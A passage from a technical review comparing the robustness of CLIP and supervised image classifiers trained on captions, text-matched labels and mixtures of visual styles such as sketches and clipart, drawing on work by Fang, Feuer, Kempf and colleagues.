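The ImageNet-Captions experiments have different limits. Their accuracies are low, especially on sketches, where the best CLIP model trained only on captions scored 5.0%, so they would have missed any benefit of captions that appears only in capable models. Nearly all the images are also photographs, so few captions are likely to mention a drawing or a painting, and CLIP had little chance to learn what those words mean. When Kempf and colleagues later added other visual styles to ImageNet-Captions, CLIP had higher effective robustness than supervised classifiers.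 Finally, Flickr captions often describe the occasion more than the picture, so Fang and colleagues did not test the effect of rich captions, which mention much of what an image shows beyond its class name. In later theoretical work, researchers argue that such captions can improve robustness even when the images stay the same.

### Labels read from captions

Fang and colleagues used text matching for one classifier. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) used it much more widely, and without SimCLR, in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*. Their program searches each caption for class names and synonyms, assigns the matching label, and drops the image if nothing matches. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on these labels and CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on the captions.

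Feuer and colleagues mainly claim that such classifiers can be more robust than CLIP, depending on the data. The classifiers always did worse than CLIP when trained on YFCC, but sometimes did better on LAION and on Conceptual 12M, Google's collection of web images with alt-text. They mostly measure robustness as the plain average of a model's accuracies on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

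The most striking case is a classifier trained on 8 million LAION images. It had an average of 28.6% under shift, compared with 25.7% for a CLIP model trained on 13.7 million, although CLIP was slightly more accurate on ImageNet (35.1% to 34.2%). But the two models did not learn from the same images. The program found a match for only about 20% of LAION captions, so 8 million labelled images must have come from a pool of roughly 40 million, about three times as many as CLIP saw. When both methods used exactly the same images, the results were less favourable to the classifiers:

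| Images | CLIP, ImageNet (%) | CLIP, under shift (%) | Classifier, ImageNet (%) | Classifier, under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, 3.9 million | 23.8 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 8.0 |
| LAION, 2.6 million | 33.2 | 24.2 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Conceptual 12M, 2.4 million | 18.9 | 15.8 | 21.1 | 17.0 |

CLIP did better in two of the three comparisons. On LAION, the classifier was more accurate on sketches (25.9% to CLIP's 21.7%) but much less accurate on ImageNet-R (29.9% to CLIP's 39.8%), so the better model depends on the test even within one dataset. On Conceptual 12M, the classifier's lead under distribution shift is smaller than its lead on ImageNet, so it may have no advantage in effective robustness.

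Feuer and colleagues suspect that text matching works better on LAION than on YFCC because LAION's makers filtered their data more strictly. That filtering used CLIP, so any classifier trained on LAION benefits indirectly from a model that learned from captions. The accuracy of text matching does vary between datasets. About 89% of the labels it assigned to the ImageNet photographs were correct, but in OpenImages, whose images were not selected for particular classes, it gave the right label to fewer than 10% of all images.

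The same experiments provide some of the clearest support for Fang and colleagues' view that the images matter. CLIP models trained on 14.8 million YFCC images and 13.7 million LAION images had similar accuracies on ImageNet (32.4% and 35.1%) and ImageNetV2 (28.0% and 29.4%). But the LAION model scored 42.5% on ImageNet-R and 24.1% on sketches, compared with 22.3% and 7.3% for the YFCC model. The YFCC model did better on ImageNet-A, with 13.6% compared with 6.5%. The LAION model probably did better on ImageNet-R and sketches because LAION contains many drawings and paintings, though its captions also differ from those in YFCC.

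### How the amount of data and the classes change the result

Models trained from scratch on a few million web images are poor at telling 1,000 classes apart. To compare the methods at higher accuracy, Feuer and colleagues cut the problem to 100 ImageNet classes. They took photographs from ImageNet-Captions, added more than 50,000 that they labelled by hand, and called the resulting set of about 124,000 images ImageNet-100. They then added images from other sources, with text-matched labels for the classifier and the original captions for CLIP:

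| Training images | CLIP, ImageNet-100 (%) | CLIP, under shift (%) | Classifier, ImageNet-100 (%) | Classifier, under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 alone (124,000) | 57.4 | 21.7 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| With LAION images of the 100 classes (578,000) | 58.3 | 31.7 | 81.1 | 43.8 |
| With LAION and YFCC images of the 100 classes (953,000) | 62.0 | 32.2 | 81.7 | 46.7 |
| With YFCC images of all 1,000 classes (4.1 million) | 69.8 | 32.7 | 55.3 | 17.9 |

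With up to a million images of the tested classes, the classifier does far better than CLIP. Most of the images added in the last row show classes outside the test, and adding them helped CLIP but badly hurt the classifier. Feuer and colleagues infer that CLIP learns something about the tested classes from words for other things. In support, they report that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 57.4% to 47.6% when they replaced every caption word outside the class names and prompt with a blank. Its accuracy under shift fell in about the same proportion, from 21.7% to 17.7%, so the other words made CLIP more accurate but not clearly more robust at a given accuracy.

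Another possible cause of the classifier's collapse is the large share of wrong labels in text-matched YFCC data. A classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with clean labels still scored 73.6% on the 100-class test.

In a follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) renamed the collection JANuS and trained on up to 2.4 million images. The classifier's accuracy under shift rose from 42% with 120,000 images to 51% with about twice as many, 66% with 1.2 million and 70% with 2.4 million. The last figure is comparable to that of OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million images, so the classifier needed far fewer images to recognise 100 known classes about as well.

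They also compared more than 650 publicly available models. Together, the two parts of the study give this picture:

| Comparison | Classes in the test | Training images | Higher average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100 varied classes | Below about 480,000 | About equal |
| Same images | 100 varied classes | 480,000 to 2.4 million | Classifier |
| Public models | 100 varied classes | Most sizes | CLIP |
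| Public models | 1,000 classes, or 100 dog breeds | Below 400 million | No reliable advantage for CLIP |
| Public models | 1,000 classes, or 100 dog breeds | Above 400 million | Possibly CLIP |

The evidence in the last row is weak because the largest classifiers were trained on half as much data as the largest CLIP models and differed from them in design.

The choice of classes matters because people who post a photograph of a dog often write "dog" and rarely write "Lhasa". A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M reached 74.1% on the 100 varied classes but only 8.6% on the 100 dog breeds. Even after Feuer and colleagues removed every image whose caption named an ImageNet class, a model trained on the remaining 10 million got 32.9% on the varied classes and 3.4% on the breeds. Captions carry a good deal of information about broad categories but very little about fine distinctions. Class names can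 also be ambiguous. OpenAI's list for ImageNet has two classes called "missile" and two called "sunglasses", and zero-shot CLIP cannot tell classes with the same name apart.

These results compare raw accuracy under shift, and the ranking by effective robustness can differ. On sets of 100 classes, OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP averaged 85.2% on the standard test and 71.8% under shift. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on more than 900 million images averaged 95.2% and 76.1%. The classifier is more accurate on both, but its accuracy falls by 19 points under shift, compared with 13 for CLIP. Without a fitted baseline, the smaller drop does not prove that CLIP has higher effective robustness.

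Raw accuracy also depends heavily on how well a model is trained. On essentially the same 120,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier averaged 33% under shift in the 2022 study and 42% in 2023, when Feuer and colleagues searched systematically for good training settings. That 9-point difference is as large as many of those between CLIP and classifiers. The network's design matters as well. With 1.2 million JANuS images, a small vision transformer averaged 46% under shift, compared with 66% for the ResNet-50, though the transformer was also 8 points less accurate on the standard test.

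### Classifiers trained on caption words at web scale

Text matching discards every image whose caption does not name a class on the list. More recent classifiers avoid this by treating the words of the captions as the classes. *CatLIP* (Mehta, Horton and colleagues, 2024) takes the nouns from each caption and maps them to entries in WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms. It keeps entries that occur more than 500 times and trains the network to predict which of them apply to each image. On 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the public DataComp collection, training was 2.7 times as fast as for CLIP. After further training on ImageNet, the CatLIP model reached 84.3% accuracy and the paper's CLIP model reached 84.4%.

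Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, go further and keep every word. Their method, SuperClass, splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 49,000 and treats each token as a class. Common tokens such as "the" reveal little about an image, so each token $c$ in the caption gets a weight

$$w_c = \log \frac{|D|}{1 + \text{df}(c)},$$

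where $|D|$ is the number of captions in the dataset and $\text{df}(c)$ is the number that contain the token. The weights, scaled to add up to one, become the target probabilities $\hat{y}_c$, and the loss is an ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{c} \hat{y}_c \log p_c.$$

Suppose a caption consists of "the" and "dog", and that half of all captions contain "the" while one in a hundred contains "dog". The weights are 0.69 and 4.61, so the targets are 0.13 for "the" and 0.87 for "dog". There is no text encoder, and the loss does not compare images with the captions of other images.

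Huang and colleagues trained SuperClass and CLIP with the same image network on the same DataComp data, showing each model 1.28 billion examples. A simple classifier trained on the fixed image features reached 82.6% on ImageNet with SuperClass and 81.9% with CLIP. To test zero-shot classification, they froze the image network and trained a text encoder to match it. SuperClass then scored 73.6% and CLIP 71.4%. Training the text encoder uses a contrastive loss, but it cannot change the image features.

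Neither group tested its models on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or any of the other shifted test sets, so their results do not show whether classifiers of this kind are as robust as CLIP. Equal ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to equal robustness, particularly after further training on ImageNet. Feuer and colleagues report one case in which four epochs of such training raised a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 83% but lowered its average accuracy under shift from 72% to 69%.

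A robustness test of SuperClass would be especially informative because it trains on nearly all the words that CLIP does, ignoring only their order and how often each one occurs in a caption. If SuperClass matched CLIP's effective robustness on the same images, the contrastive loss could hardly be the cause of CLIP's lead, though the words still might be. The experiments on ImageNet-Captions cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the words, because they either replace the captions and the loss together or, with template captions, remove every word except the class name.

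## Adding sketches, clipart and paintings to the training data of both models

Fang and colleagues used ImageNet-Captions to compare captions with labels on the same images, but almost all of those images were photographs. Kempf and colleagues added images in other visual styles to these photographs and trained both CLIP and a supervised classifier on the mixtures. This let them vary the number of styles while keeping each method's network, training procedure and approximate amount of data the same.

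Kempf and colleagues mainly study when CLIP can recognise objects in a style missing from its training data. They discuss classifiers mostly in an appendix and do not mention them in the abstract. Their comparison of CLIP with classifiers is still close to a controlled test of how visual variety affects the two methods, and the results are less one-sided than the short description in the main text suggests.

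### The training mixtures

Every mixture starts with photographs from ImageNet-Captions and from the "real" domain of DomainNet. The DomainNet photographs are included because some of DomainNet's 345 classes have no counterpart in ImageNet. Without them, adding drawings would also have added new classes, and any change in accuracy could have come from the drawings or the new classes.

Kempf and colleagues then added images from DomainNet's other five domains: clipart, infographs, paintings, quickdraw doodles and sketches. They tested one domain at a time and held back 15 classes for the test. Penguins are one of these classes and cats are not, so when sketches are the test domain, the training images look like this:

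| Setup | Training images of penguins | Training images of cats |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | Photographs | Photographs |
| Held-out-domain | Photographs, clipart, infographs, paintings, doodles | Photographs, clipart, infographs, paintings, doodles |
| Partly-seen-domain, no other domains added | Photographs | Photographs, sketches |
| Partly-seen-domain, other domains added | Photographs, clipart, infographs, paintings, doodles | All six domains |

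Every model is tested on sketches of penguins and the other 14 classes. The training data always includes photographs of penguins but never sketches of them, so failures on penguin sketches come from the style rather than the object. The first two setups best isolate the effect of domain diversity because their training data contains no sketches from DomainNet.

Adding five domains would make the training set larger, so the researchers removed images until the sizes were comparable. They kept the proportions of the domains, and of the classes within each domain, roughly the same. For a given test domain, the held-out-domain mixture and both partly-seen mixtures are the same size. The natural-only set is slightly smaller because all five tests use the same one. This difference in size is unlikely to matter much, since adding more images of the same kind usually doesn't change effective robustness.

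Sizes differ between test domains, as DomainNet has more than three times as many doodles as clipart images. Comparing setups is therefore safer than comparing test domains.

### The fifteen test classes

The test classes are aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. Kempf and colleagues drew them at random from the 147 DomainNet classes that match exactly one ImageNet class. They kept only the first class drawn from each broad category, such as furniture or mammals, and rejected a few that seemed too similar to those already chosen. They wanted varied classes that a model could not recognise by a simple cue such as colour.

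CLIP has to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the 15 classes, so that a class with many images doesn't dominate the result.

With only 15 classes, though, each class counts for 6.7 points. A model that goes from recognising no saxophones to recognising half of them gains 3.3 points overall. Some of the differences between CLIP and the classifier are about this size, and retraining with new random seeds cannot show whether they would hold for another 15 classes.

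### What each model learned from

Kempf and colleagues captioned each ImageNet photograph for CLIP with its Flickr title, tags and any description, to make the caption as descriptive as possible.

DomainNet has no captions, so each image was given one from a template picked at random from a set of six. A sketch of a penguin might get "a sketch of a penguin" or "a penguin is visible in a drawing". The caption always includes the class, but about half of the time it has a general word ("image" or "picture") in place of the name of the style. It gives CLIP no other information about what the image shows.

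At test time CLIP used OpenAI's text prompts, which already mention paintings and sketches, and six new ones that mention clipart, infographs and quickdraw.

Training the classifier on both datasets required a single list of labels, but ImageNet has separate classes for more than 100 breeds of dog, while DomainNet has one class for all dogs. The researchers assigned 450 ImageNet classes to DomainNet classes by hand, so photographs of every matched breed were labeled "dog". The other 550 ImageNet classes kept their own labels, which brought the total to 895 with the 345 DomainNet classes.

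Both models used a ResNet-50 as the image network and the same random alterations of the training images. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) named the classifier's network "rn50-clip" in their released code, *understanding-clip-ood*, so it is probably the modified ResNet-50 that OpenAI designed for CLIP. If so, the network's design cannot explain a difference between the methods.

### Results with one domain held out

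The table gives the final balanced accuracy on the 15 classes, averaged over three training runs:

| Test domain | CLIP, natural-only (%) | CLIP, domain held out (%) | Change (points) | Classifier, natural-only (%) | Classifier, domain held out (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3 | 27.4 | +7.1 | 17.6 | 30.8 | +13.2 |
| Infograph | 11.8 | 13.6 | +1.8 | 10.9 | 14.5 | +3.6 |
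| Painting | 34.1 | 33.8 | −0.3 | 32.6 | 35.7 | +3.1 |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 4.8 | +4.0 | 0.7 | 10.1 | +9.4 |
| Sketch | 19.5 | 30.1 | +10.6 | 15.0 | 27.4 | +12.4 |
| Average | 17.3 | 21.9 | +4.6 | 15.4 | 23.7 | +8.3 |

Training on more styles helped both models recognise objects in a style absent from their training data. A CLIP model whose training data included clipart, infographs, paintings and doodles, but no sketches, recognised 30.1% of the sketches, against 19.5% for a model trained on photographs. CLIP also improved on other measures of accuracy, such as whether the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

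The classifier's accuracy rose more than CLIP's on all five domains, and nearly twice as much on average. When both models were trained only on photographs, CLIP was more accurate on all five, by an average of 1.9 points. With a diverse training set, the classifier was more accurate on all except sketches, by an average of 1.8 points.

With only three runs per model, some of these leads are uncertain. The classifier's 0.9-point lead on infographs is within the variation between runs, so it could easily be chance. Its leads of 3.4 points on clipart and 1.9 on paintings, and CLIP's 2.7-point lead on sketches, are only slightly larger than the variation on those domains. The classifier's 5.3-point lead on quickdraw is clear, although both models did badly there. The classifier gained more from diversity than CLIP did in all five domains, so that result is better supported than its lead on any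 single domain except quickdraw.

### How CLIP can be less accurate and still have higher effective robustness

Kempf and colleagues write in the main text that CLIP "consistently exhibits higher performance compared to the classifiers". This refers to their plots of effective robustness, where CLIP's points generally lie above the classifier's. It would be wrong for four of the five domains if it referred to the final accuracies with a domain held out.

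Suppose CLIP finishes training with 50% in-distribution accuracy and 27.4% accuracy on clipart. The classifier reaches 50% in-distribution accuracy partway through its training, when it gets 25% on clipart, and finishes with 60% and 30.8%. (The 27.4% and 30.8% are real, and the other figures are invented.) CLIP is then more accurate on clipart at the same in-distribution accuracy, even though the classifier has the higher clipart accuracy once both are fully trained.

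Wherever CLIP had the higher curve but the lower final accuracy on the test domain, the classifier must have finished training with higher in-distribution accuracy. Accuracy on the test domain generally rises with in-distribution accuracy, so a classifier on a lower curve can only overtake CLIP by moving further along that curve. This fits Fang and colleagues' result on ImageNet-Captions, where the classifier finished 17 points ahead of CLIP on ImageNet.

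The classifier's in-distribution accuracy must exceed CLIP's by an amount that depends on the domain. If CLIP reaches 50% and the trend for both models has a slope of 0.9 on the logit scale, CLIP has higher effective robustness on infographs and paintings when the classifier's in-distribution accuracy is above about 52%. The threshold is 55% for clipart and 71% for quickdraw. Given the 17-point gap on ImageNet-Captions, it is easy to believe that the classifier exceeds the thresholds for infographs, paintings and clipart, but more doubtful that it exceeds the one for quickdraw.

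Kempf and colleagues are more cautious in the appendix than in the main text. They describe CLIP there as slightly more robust, and add that classifiers can sometimes generalise about as well as CLIP when a whole domain is held out. CLIP's advantage is clearer when the training data includes part of the test domain.

They also give the in-distribution accuracies only as points in plots, and they do not calculate a score for CLIP's lead. Readers can see which curve is higher, but cannot easily tell by how many points or whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs. Where the best classifiers overtake CLIP, they do so at in-distribution accuracies that CLIP never reached, so there is no CLIP model of equal accuracy to compare them with.

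A model can also gain a small lead in effective robustness without understanding unfamiliar styles any better, because errors that affect all styles equally can raise the score, much as random guessing does. For example, CLIP's image network could be exactly as good as the classifier's, while its text encoder confuses some class names and makes CLIP lose 11% of its correct answers on both photographs and clipart. If the classifier has 60% in-distribution accuracy and 30.8% on clipart, CLIP would have 53.4% and 27.4%. With the same slope of 0.9, the classifier's trend predicts only 25.9% on clipart for a model with 53.4% in-distribution accuracy. CLIP would therefore appear to have 1.5 points of effective robustness, although it differs from the classifier only in making more mistakes.

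There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility makes a slight lead for the less accurate model weak evidence of more robust features. The natural-only results are stronger in this respect because CLIP had higher raw accuracy on all five domains, which errors of this kind could not have produced.

### A lead on photographs that earlier experiments did not find

CLIP's lead in the natural-only setup is unexpected, because Fang and colleagues trained models on most of the same photographs and found no advantage for CLIP, even on sketches. In the newer experiment, CLIP recognised 19.5% of the sketches and the classifier 15.0%, a difference much larger than the variation between runs.

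The two experiments differ in ways that could account for this. The natural-only setup includes DomainNet photographs, whose template captions always name the class, while Flickr text often doesn't name it clearly. Any advantage from CLIP's training may be easier to see in a model that has learned the class names properly.

DomainNet's classes are also broader than ImageNet's. On DomainNet, a model has to recognise a lion or a bed, whereas on ImageNet it has to tell one terrier from another. Feuer and colleagues found that web captions carry much more information about broad categories than about breeds, so a test with broad classes should suit CLIP. The classifier also had to learn 550 ImageNet classes that were not part of the test.

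Whichever explanation is right, CLIP's lead in this experiment did not come from visual variety in the training data. CLIP led when the data was almost entirely photographs, and its lead in raw accuracy disappeared on most domains when the data became more diverse.

### How far diversity goes, and which styles help

A model can do much better on a style if it has seen the tested classes in that style. Kempf and colleagues measured this by training CLIP on all six domains with nothing left out, which gives a rough ceiling for each test:

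| Test domain | CLIP, natural-only (%) | CLIP, domain held out (%) | CLIP, nothing held out (%) | Share of the gap closed by diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3 | 27.4 | 36.6 | 44% |
| Infograph | 11.8 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 26% |
| Painting | 34.1 | 33.8 | 41.8 | None |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 4.8 | 51.5 | 8% |
| Sketch | 19.5 | 30.1 | 44.3 | 43% |

For clipart and sketches, training on the other styles gave CLIP a little under half of the benefit of training on the tested style itself. For doodles it gave very little benefit, even though CLIP could learn to recognise about half of the doodles when it trained on them. A large part of the accuracy of a model trained on web data could therefore come from having seen drawings of the same objects, so it shouldn't all be credited to an ability to handle new styles. The published results don't include the classifier's accuracy when it trains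 on the tested style.

The differences between domains suggest that the number of styles matters less than which styles are included. To examine this for CLIP, the researchers started with photographs and part of the test domain, then added one domain at a time until the training set contained all six. Some additions helped a great deal, some barely mattered and a few slightly lowered accuracy.

The effect of adding a style also depended on which styles were already in the training set. When clipart was the test domain, sketches and doodles were the most useful styles to add first. Once the training set contained sketches, paintings and infographs were better next choices than doodles. Sketches and doodles are both mostly black-and-white or grey outlines of objects. Kempf and colleagues suspect that CLIP learns similar features from the two, so adding the second helps little, but they leave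 this for future work.

The same idea might explain why diversity did not help CLIP with paintings. Paintings often contain about as much detail as photographs, and CLIP recognised more of them than of any other style after training on photographs alone, so adding clipart, doodles and sketches may have helped little. But the classifier gained 3.1 points on paintings from the same mixture, so similarity to photographs cannot be the whole explanation.

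### Checks with other networks, datasets and losses

Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes, one at a time, to test whether the benefit of diversity depends on the experiment's details. They tried two transformer-based image networks (ViT-S-32 and Swin-T) and replaced ImageNet-Captions with each of two larger sets of captioned web images (CC3M, with about 3 million images, and Conceptual 12M). They also tried SigLIP, a version of CLIP's loss that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, and BLIP, a method that adds further training tasks to the contrastive loss.

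| Version | Clipart, natural-only (%) | Clipart, held out (%) | Sketch, natural-only (%) | Sketch, held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ResNet-50, ImageNet-Captions, CLIP loss) | 19.4 | 27.1 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| ViT-S-32 network | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Swin-T network | 17.1 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| CC3M as base | 32.2 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Conceptual 12M as base | 39.6 | 46.1 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
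| SigLIP loss | 20.4 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| BLIP | 37.1 | 61.8 | 35.7 | 58.6 |

The figures for the original version differ slightly from the averages given earlier, presumably because they come from a single run. In the six changed versions, accuracy rose with diversity in 11 of 12 comparisons and fell by 0.6 points in the other, which used CC3M with clipart as the test domain.

The gain was between 2 and 4 points with the two transformers. BLIP gained more than 20 points on both domains, but its image and text encoders had already been trained on other data, so its results do not come only from the controlled mixtures.

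The larger base datasets mostly produced smaller gains than ImageNet-Captions. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the DomainNet images making up a smaller part of the training data and to the web collections already containing images that were not photographs. They found many sketches and clipart images in Conceptual 12M, so "natural-only" is not an accurate description of that version, and no domain was truly held out. This probably helps to explain how its CLIP model could recognise 48.3% of sketches before the researchers added any other styles.

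These checks make it fairly safe to conclude that diversity helps CLIP when the base dataset has between half a million and about 10 million images. The checks covered only clipart and sketches, which the researchers chose because diversity had produced the largest gains there. Larger experiments would need a bigger collection of images sorted by style, and the researchers knew of none. They suggest sorting the images in LAION, but did not have the computing power to train on them.

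None of the checks included a classifier, so the comparison between the two methods covers only one type of network, one base dataset and one set of 15 classes. Repeating the comparison on Conceptual 12M with labels taken from the captions would be useful, especially since Feuer and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such labels could match CLIP there.

### Other differences between the two models

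The experiment controls the images well, but CLIP and the classifier differed in more than their use of captions or labels.

The training procedures were quite different:

| | CLIP | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training data | 32 | 90 |
| Images per batch | 1,024 | 256 |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
| Initial or peak learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
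| How the learning rate falls | Smoothly | To a tenth at epochs 30, 50 and 70 |

The classifier saw each image nearly three times as often as CLIP did and updated its weights about 11 times as often. These are normal choices for each method, and Kempf and colleagues largely followed the settings of Fang and colleagues. But some of the classifier's lead in raw accuracy could come from longer training. Feuer and colleagues gained 9 points, mainly from better training settings, which is more than any difference between CLIP and the classifier in this experiment.

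Comparing the models at equal in-distribution accuracy removes part of this problem, since models tend to stay on the same line as they train, but it may not remove all of it. When the classifier ends up more accurate in distribution, the comparison matches an earlier stage of its training with a later stage of CLIP's. The two optimisers may also produce different lines even for the same method.

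The shared class list probably helped the classifier. Someone had matched ImageNet classes to DomainNet classes by hand, so an ImageNet photograph of a penguin and a DomainNet cartoon of one had the same label, and the loss pushed the network to treat them alike. CLIP had to connect them through their captions, and while the cartoon's caption contained the word "penguin", the photograph's owner might have written about a trip to the zoo. The advantage of shared labels should grow as the training data includes more styles, because there are more kinds of image to connect. This could be one reason why the classifier gained more from diversity.

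The list may also have lowered the classifier's measured accuracy. CLIP chose among 345 classes in the test. If the classifier could also answer with one of its 550 remaining ImageNet classes, it had more ways to be wrong and would have scored higher if it had chosen among only CLIP's 345.

### Caption richness as a possible cause

Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP's lead in effective robustness may come from the richness of its captions, and cite Xue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues in support. They did not test this themselves, but could have done so by training CLIP on the same mixtures with template captions for every image, including the ImageNet photographs, and checking whether the lead remained.

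The experiment gave CLIP only limited opportunity to benefit from rich captions. Every DomainNet image had a template caption, so CLIP was never trained on detailed descriptions of the clipart, infographs, paintings, doodles or sketches that the researchers added. Only the ImageNet photographs had richer captions, which came from Flickr and often described the picture poorly. If captions caused CLIP's lead, CLIP must have learned something from the photographs' captions that also helped it with drawings.

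One pattern in the raw accuracies fits this explanation. CLIP was ahead when most of its captions were rich, and lost that lead on four of five domains after the researchers added styles that had only template captions. But the class list and the classifier's longer training could also have produced this pattern. The results therefore do not fairly test how diversity affects CLIP when all the captions are rich, as they may be for some drawings and paintings on the web.

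About half of the template captions named the style of the image, as in "a sketch of a penguin", while the classifier's label was only "penguin". CLIP could therefore learn what sketches have in common as well as what penguins have in common, which might help it separate an object from the way it was drawn. Training the classifier to also predict the style of each image would make the comparison fairer and show whether these few extra words matter.

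## Unseen classes in a partly seen domain, and what the network shares between domains

When a whole style is missing from the training data, CLIP and the supervised classifier have fairly similar raw accuracy. Web data rarely leaves out a whole style, though, and is more likely to contain sketches of some objects but not others. Compositional generalization is the ability to recognise a class in a style when the two never appeared together in the training data. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats would need it to recognise sketches of dogs. Kempf and colleagues tested compositional generalization with the partly-seen-domain setup, where CLIP has its widest lead over the classifier.

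### Results for CLIP and the classifier

The table compares this setup with the held-out-domain setup. The training data in both includes the other styles, but in the partly seen setup it also includes images of the 330 untested classes in the test style.

| Test domain | CLIP, domain held out (%) | CLIP, domain partly seen (%) | Classifier, domain held out (%) | Classifier, domain partly seen (%) | CLIP's lead, partly seen (points) |
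|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 27.4 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 25.0 | 2.6 |
| Painting | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 28.6 | 6.0 |
| Sketch | 30.1 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 22.2 | 5.9 |

Training on sketches of 330 other classes did not make either model better at sketches of unseen classes, such as penguins. CLIP lost 2 points on sketches and barely changed on clipart and paintings, while the classifier lost between 5 and 7 points on all three. CLIP's lead on unseen classes is therefore mostly a result of the classifier getting worse.

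CLIP's leads in the table are in raw accuracy, so extra mistakes by CLIP could not have produced them. The classifier probably had higher in-distribution accuracy, in which case CLIP's lead in effective robustness is larger than the leads in the table. The lead on clipart is the least certain, because CLIP's accuracy there varied by about 1.5 points between training runs.

Partial exposure helped CLIP even less when the training data did not include the other styles. In four of the five domains, a model trained on photographs and part of the test domain was less accurate than one trained only on photographs, by as much as 3.2 points on clipart. The exception was quickdraw, where both models did little better than chance.

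Kempf and colleagues conclude that compositional generalization can be weaker than generalization to a completely unseen domain. However, in their checks with other networks, losses and base datasets, CLIP did better with a partly seen domain than with a held-out one in seven of twelve comparisons and worse in five. Partial exposure therefore doesn't reliably hurt or help CLIP, and the lack of a reliable benefit is surprising.

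### Why seeing some sketches can hurt

The likely cause is a learned shortcut. If the training data contains sketches of 330 classes and none of penguins, "penguin" is never the right answer for a sketch. A classifier can therefore lower its cross-entropy loss by learning to reduce the penguin score whenever an image looks like a sketch. CLIP's loss has much the same effect, because any caption about a penguin in the batch belongs to an image that isn't a sketch, and so is always a wrong match for a sketch.

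Suppose a model gives a sketch of a penguin a score of 3 for "penguin" and 2 for "duck", so it answers correctly. If the model has also learned to subtract 2 points from any class that never appeared as a sketch in training, its answer can change. Training included sketches of ducks but not penguins, so the "penguin" score drops to 1, the "duck" score stays at 2, and the model answers "duck".

The example also suggests a test. If the training sketches showed only things that are not on the list of possible answers, "penguin" and "duck" would both lose 2 points and the penguin would still win. Kempf and colleagues did this by replacing the DomainNet sketches with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, using only the ImageNet classes that have no counterpart in DomainNet:

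| Sketches in the training data | CLIP (%) | Classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (domain held out) | 30.1 | 27.4 |
| 330 classes on the answer list | 28.1 | 22.2 |
| Only classes outside the answer list | 36.9 | 30.1 |

Both models improved by about 8 points over the usual partly-seen setup and now did better than with no sketches at all. The same change raised CLIP's accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1% when the training data had no other styles.

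The replacement sketches also differ from the originals in other ways, since they come from another collection and show different objects. Kempf and colleagues dealt with most of this problem in a further experiment, where they trained CLIP on both kinds of sketch together, then removed the classes on the answer list a few at a time. Accuracy on the test classes rose fairly steadily, with two exceptions, even though the models were learning from sketches of fewer kinds of object. The improvement is therefore hard to explain except by the removal of the bias.

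The table also helps to explain why CLIP's lead is wider in a partly seen domain. The bias seems to lower both models' scores by about the same amount, 8.8 points for CLIP and 7.9 for the classifier. The models differ more in how much they gain from sketches once the bias is gone. Sketches of unrelated objects added 6.8 points for CLIP and only 2.7 for the classifier, compared with having no sketches. This suggests that CLIP isn't much better at avoiding the shortcut, but learns more about a style from pictures of other things.

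One reason might be that CLIP's template captions name the style, while the classifier's labels do not. This is a guess, and the comparison covers only sketches. The comparison also assumes that the classifier could answer only with DomainNet's 345 classes. If it could also have chosen the classes shown in the replacement sketches, the shortcut would have remained, but the classifier's 7.9-point gain suggests that it did not.

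In practice, nobody can remove the bias by leaving the test classes out of the training sketches. Zero-shot classification is meant to let users choose the classes after training, so whoever assembles the training data cannot know which ones to leave out.

### What it takes to close the remaining gap

With the bias removed, CLIP recognised 36.9% of the test sketches, compared with 19.5% for a model trained on photographs alone and 44.3% for one that also trained on sketches of the test classes. CLIP therefore got about 70% of the possible improvement without any DomainNet sketches of the test classes, such as penguins and saxophones. This is the best case that Kempf and colleagues report. With the ordinary partly seen domain, CLIP scored lower than models that also trained on the test classes in that domain, by 16.2 points on sketches, 9.0 on clipart and 7.2 on paintings.

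They also measured how many images of the test classes it takes to close the gap. Keeping the size of the training set fixed, they added 5% of the available images, then 10%, and so on up to 80%. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of images in every domain except quickdraw, where the first images helped most. In all domains, CLIP reached its highest accuracy only with all the images. If a few examples were enough for CLIP to connect what it had learned about penguins with what it had learned about sketches, accuracy should have jumped early and then levelled off.

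Adding more styles lowered accuracy when the training set already included images of every class in the test style. A CLIP model trained on photographs and sketches of every class recognised 50.3% of the test sketches. Adding the other four styles lowered this to 44.3%, and the same comparison in the other four domains showed drops of 0.6 to 4.5 points. The two training sets were the same size, so the extra styles replaced some of the sketches.

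### The failure on doodles

Partial exposure failed most severely with the quickdraw doodles. After training on doodles of 330 classes and on all the other styles, CLIP recognised 50.7% of doodles from those 330 classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the other 15.

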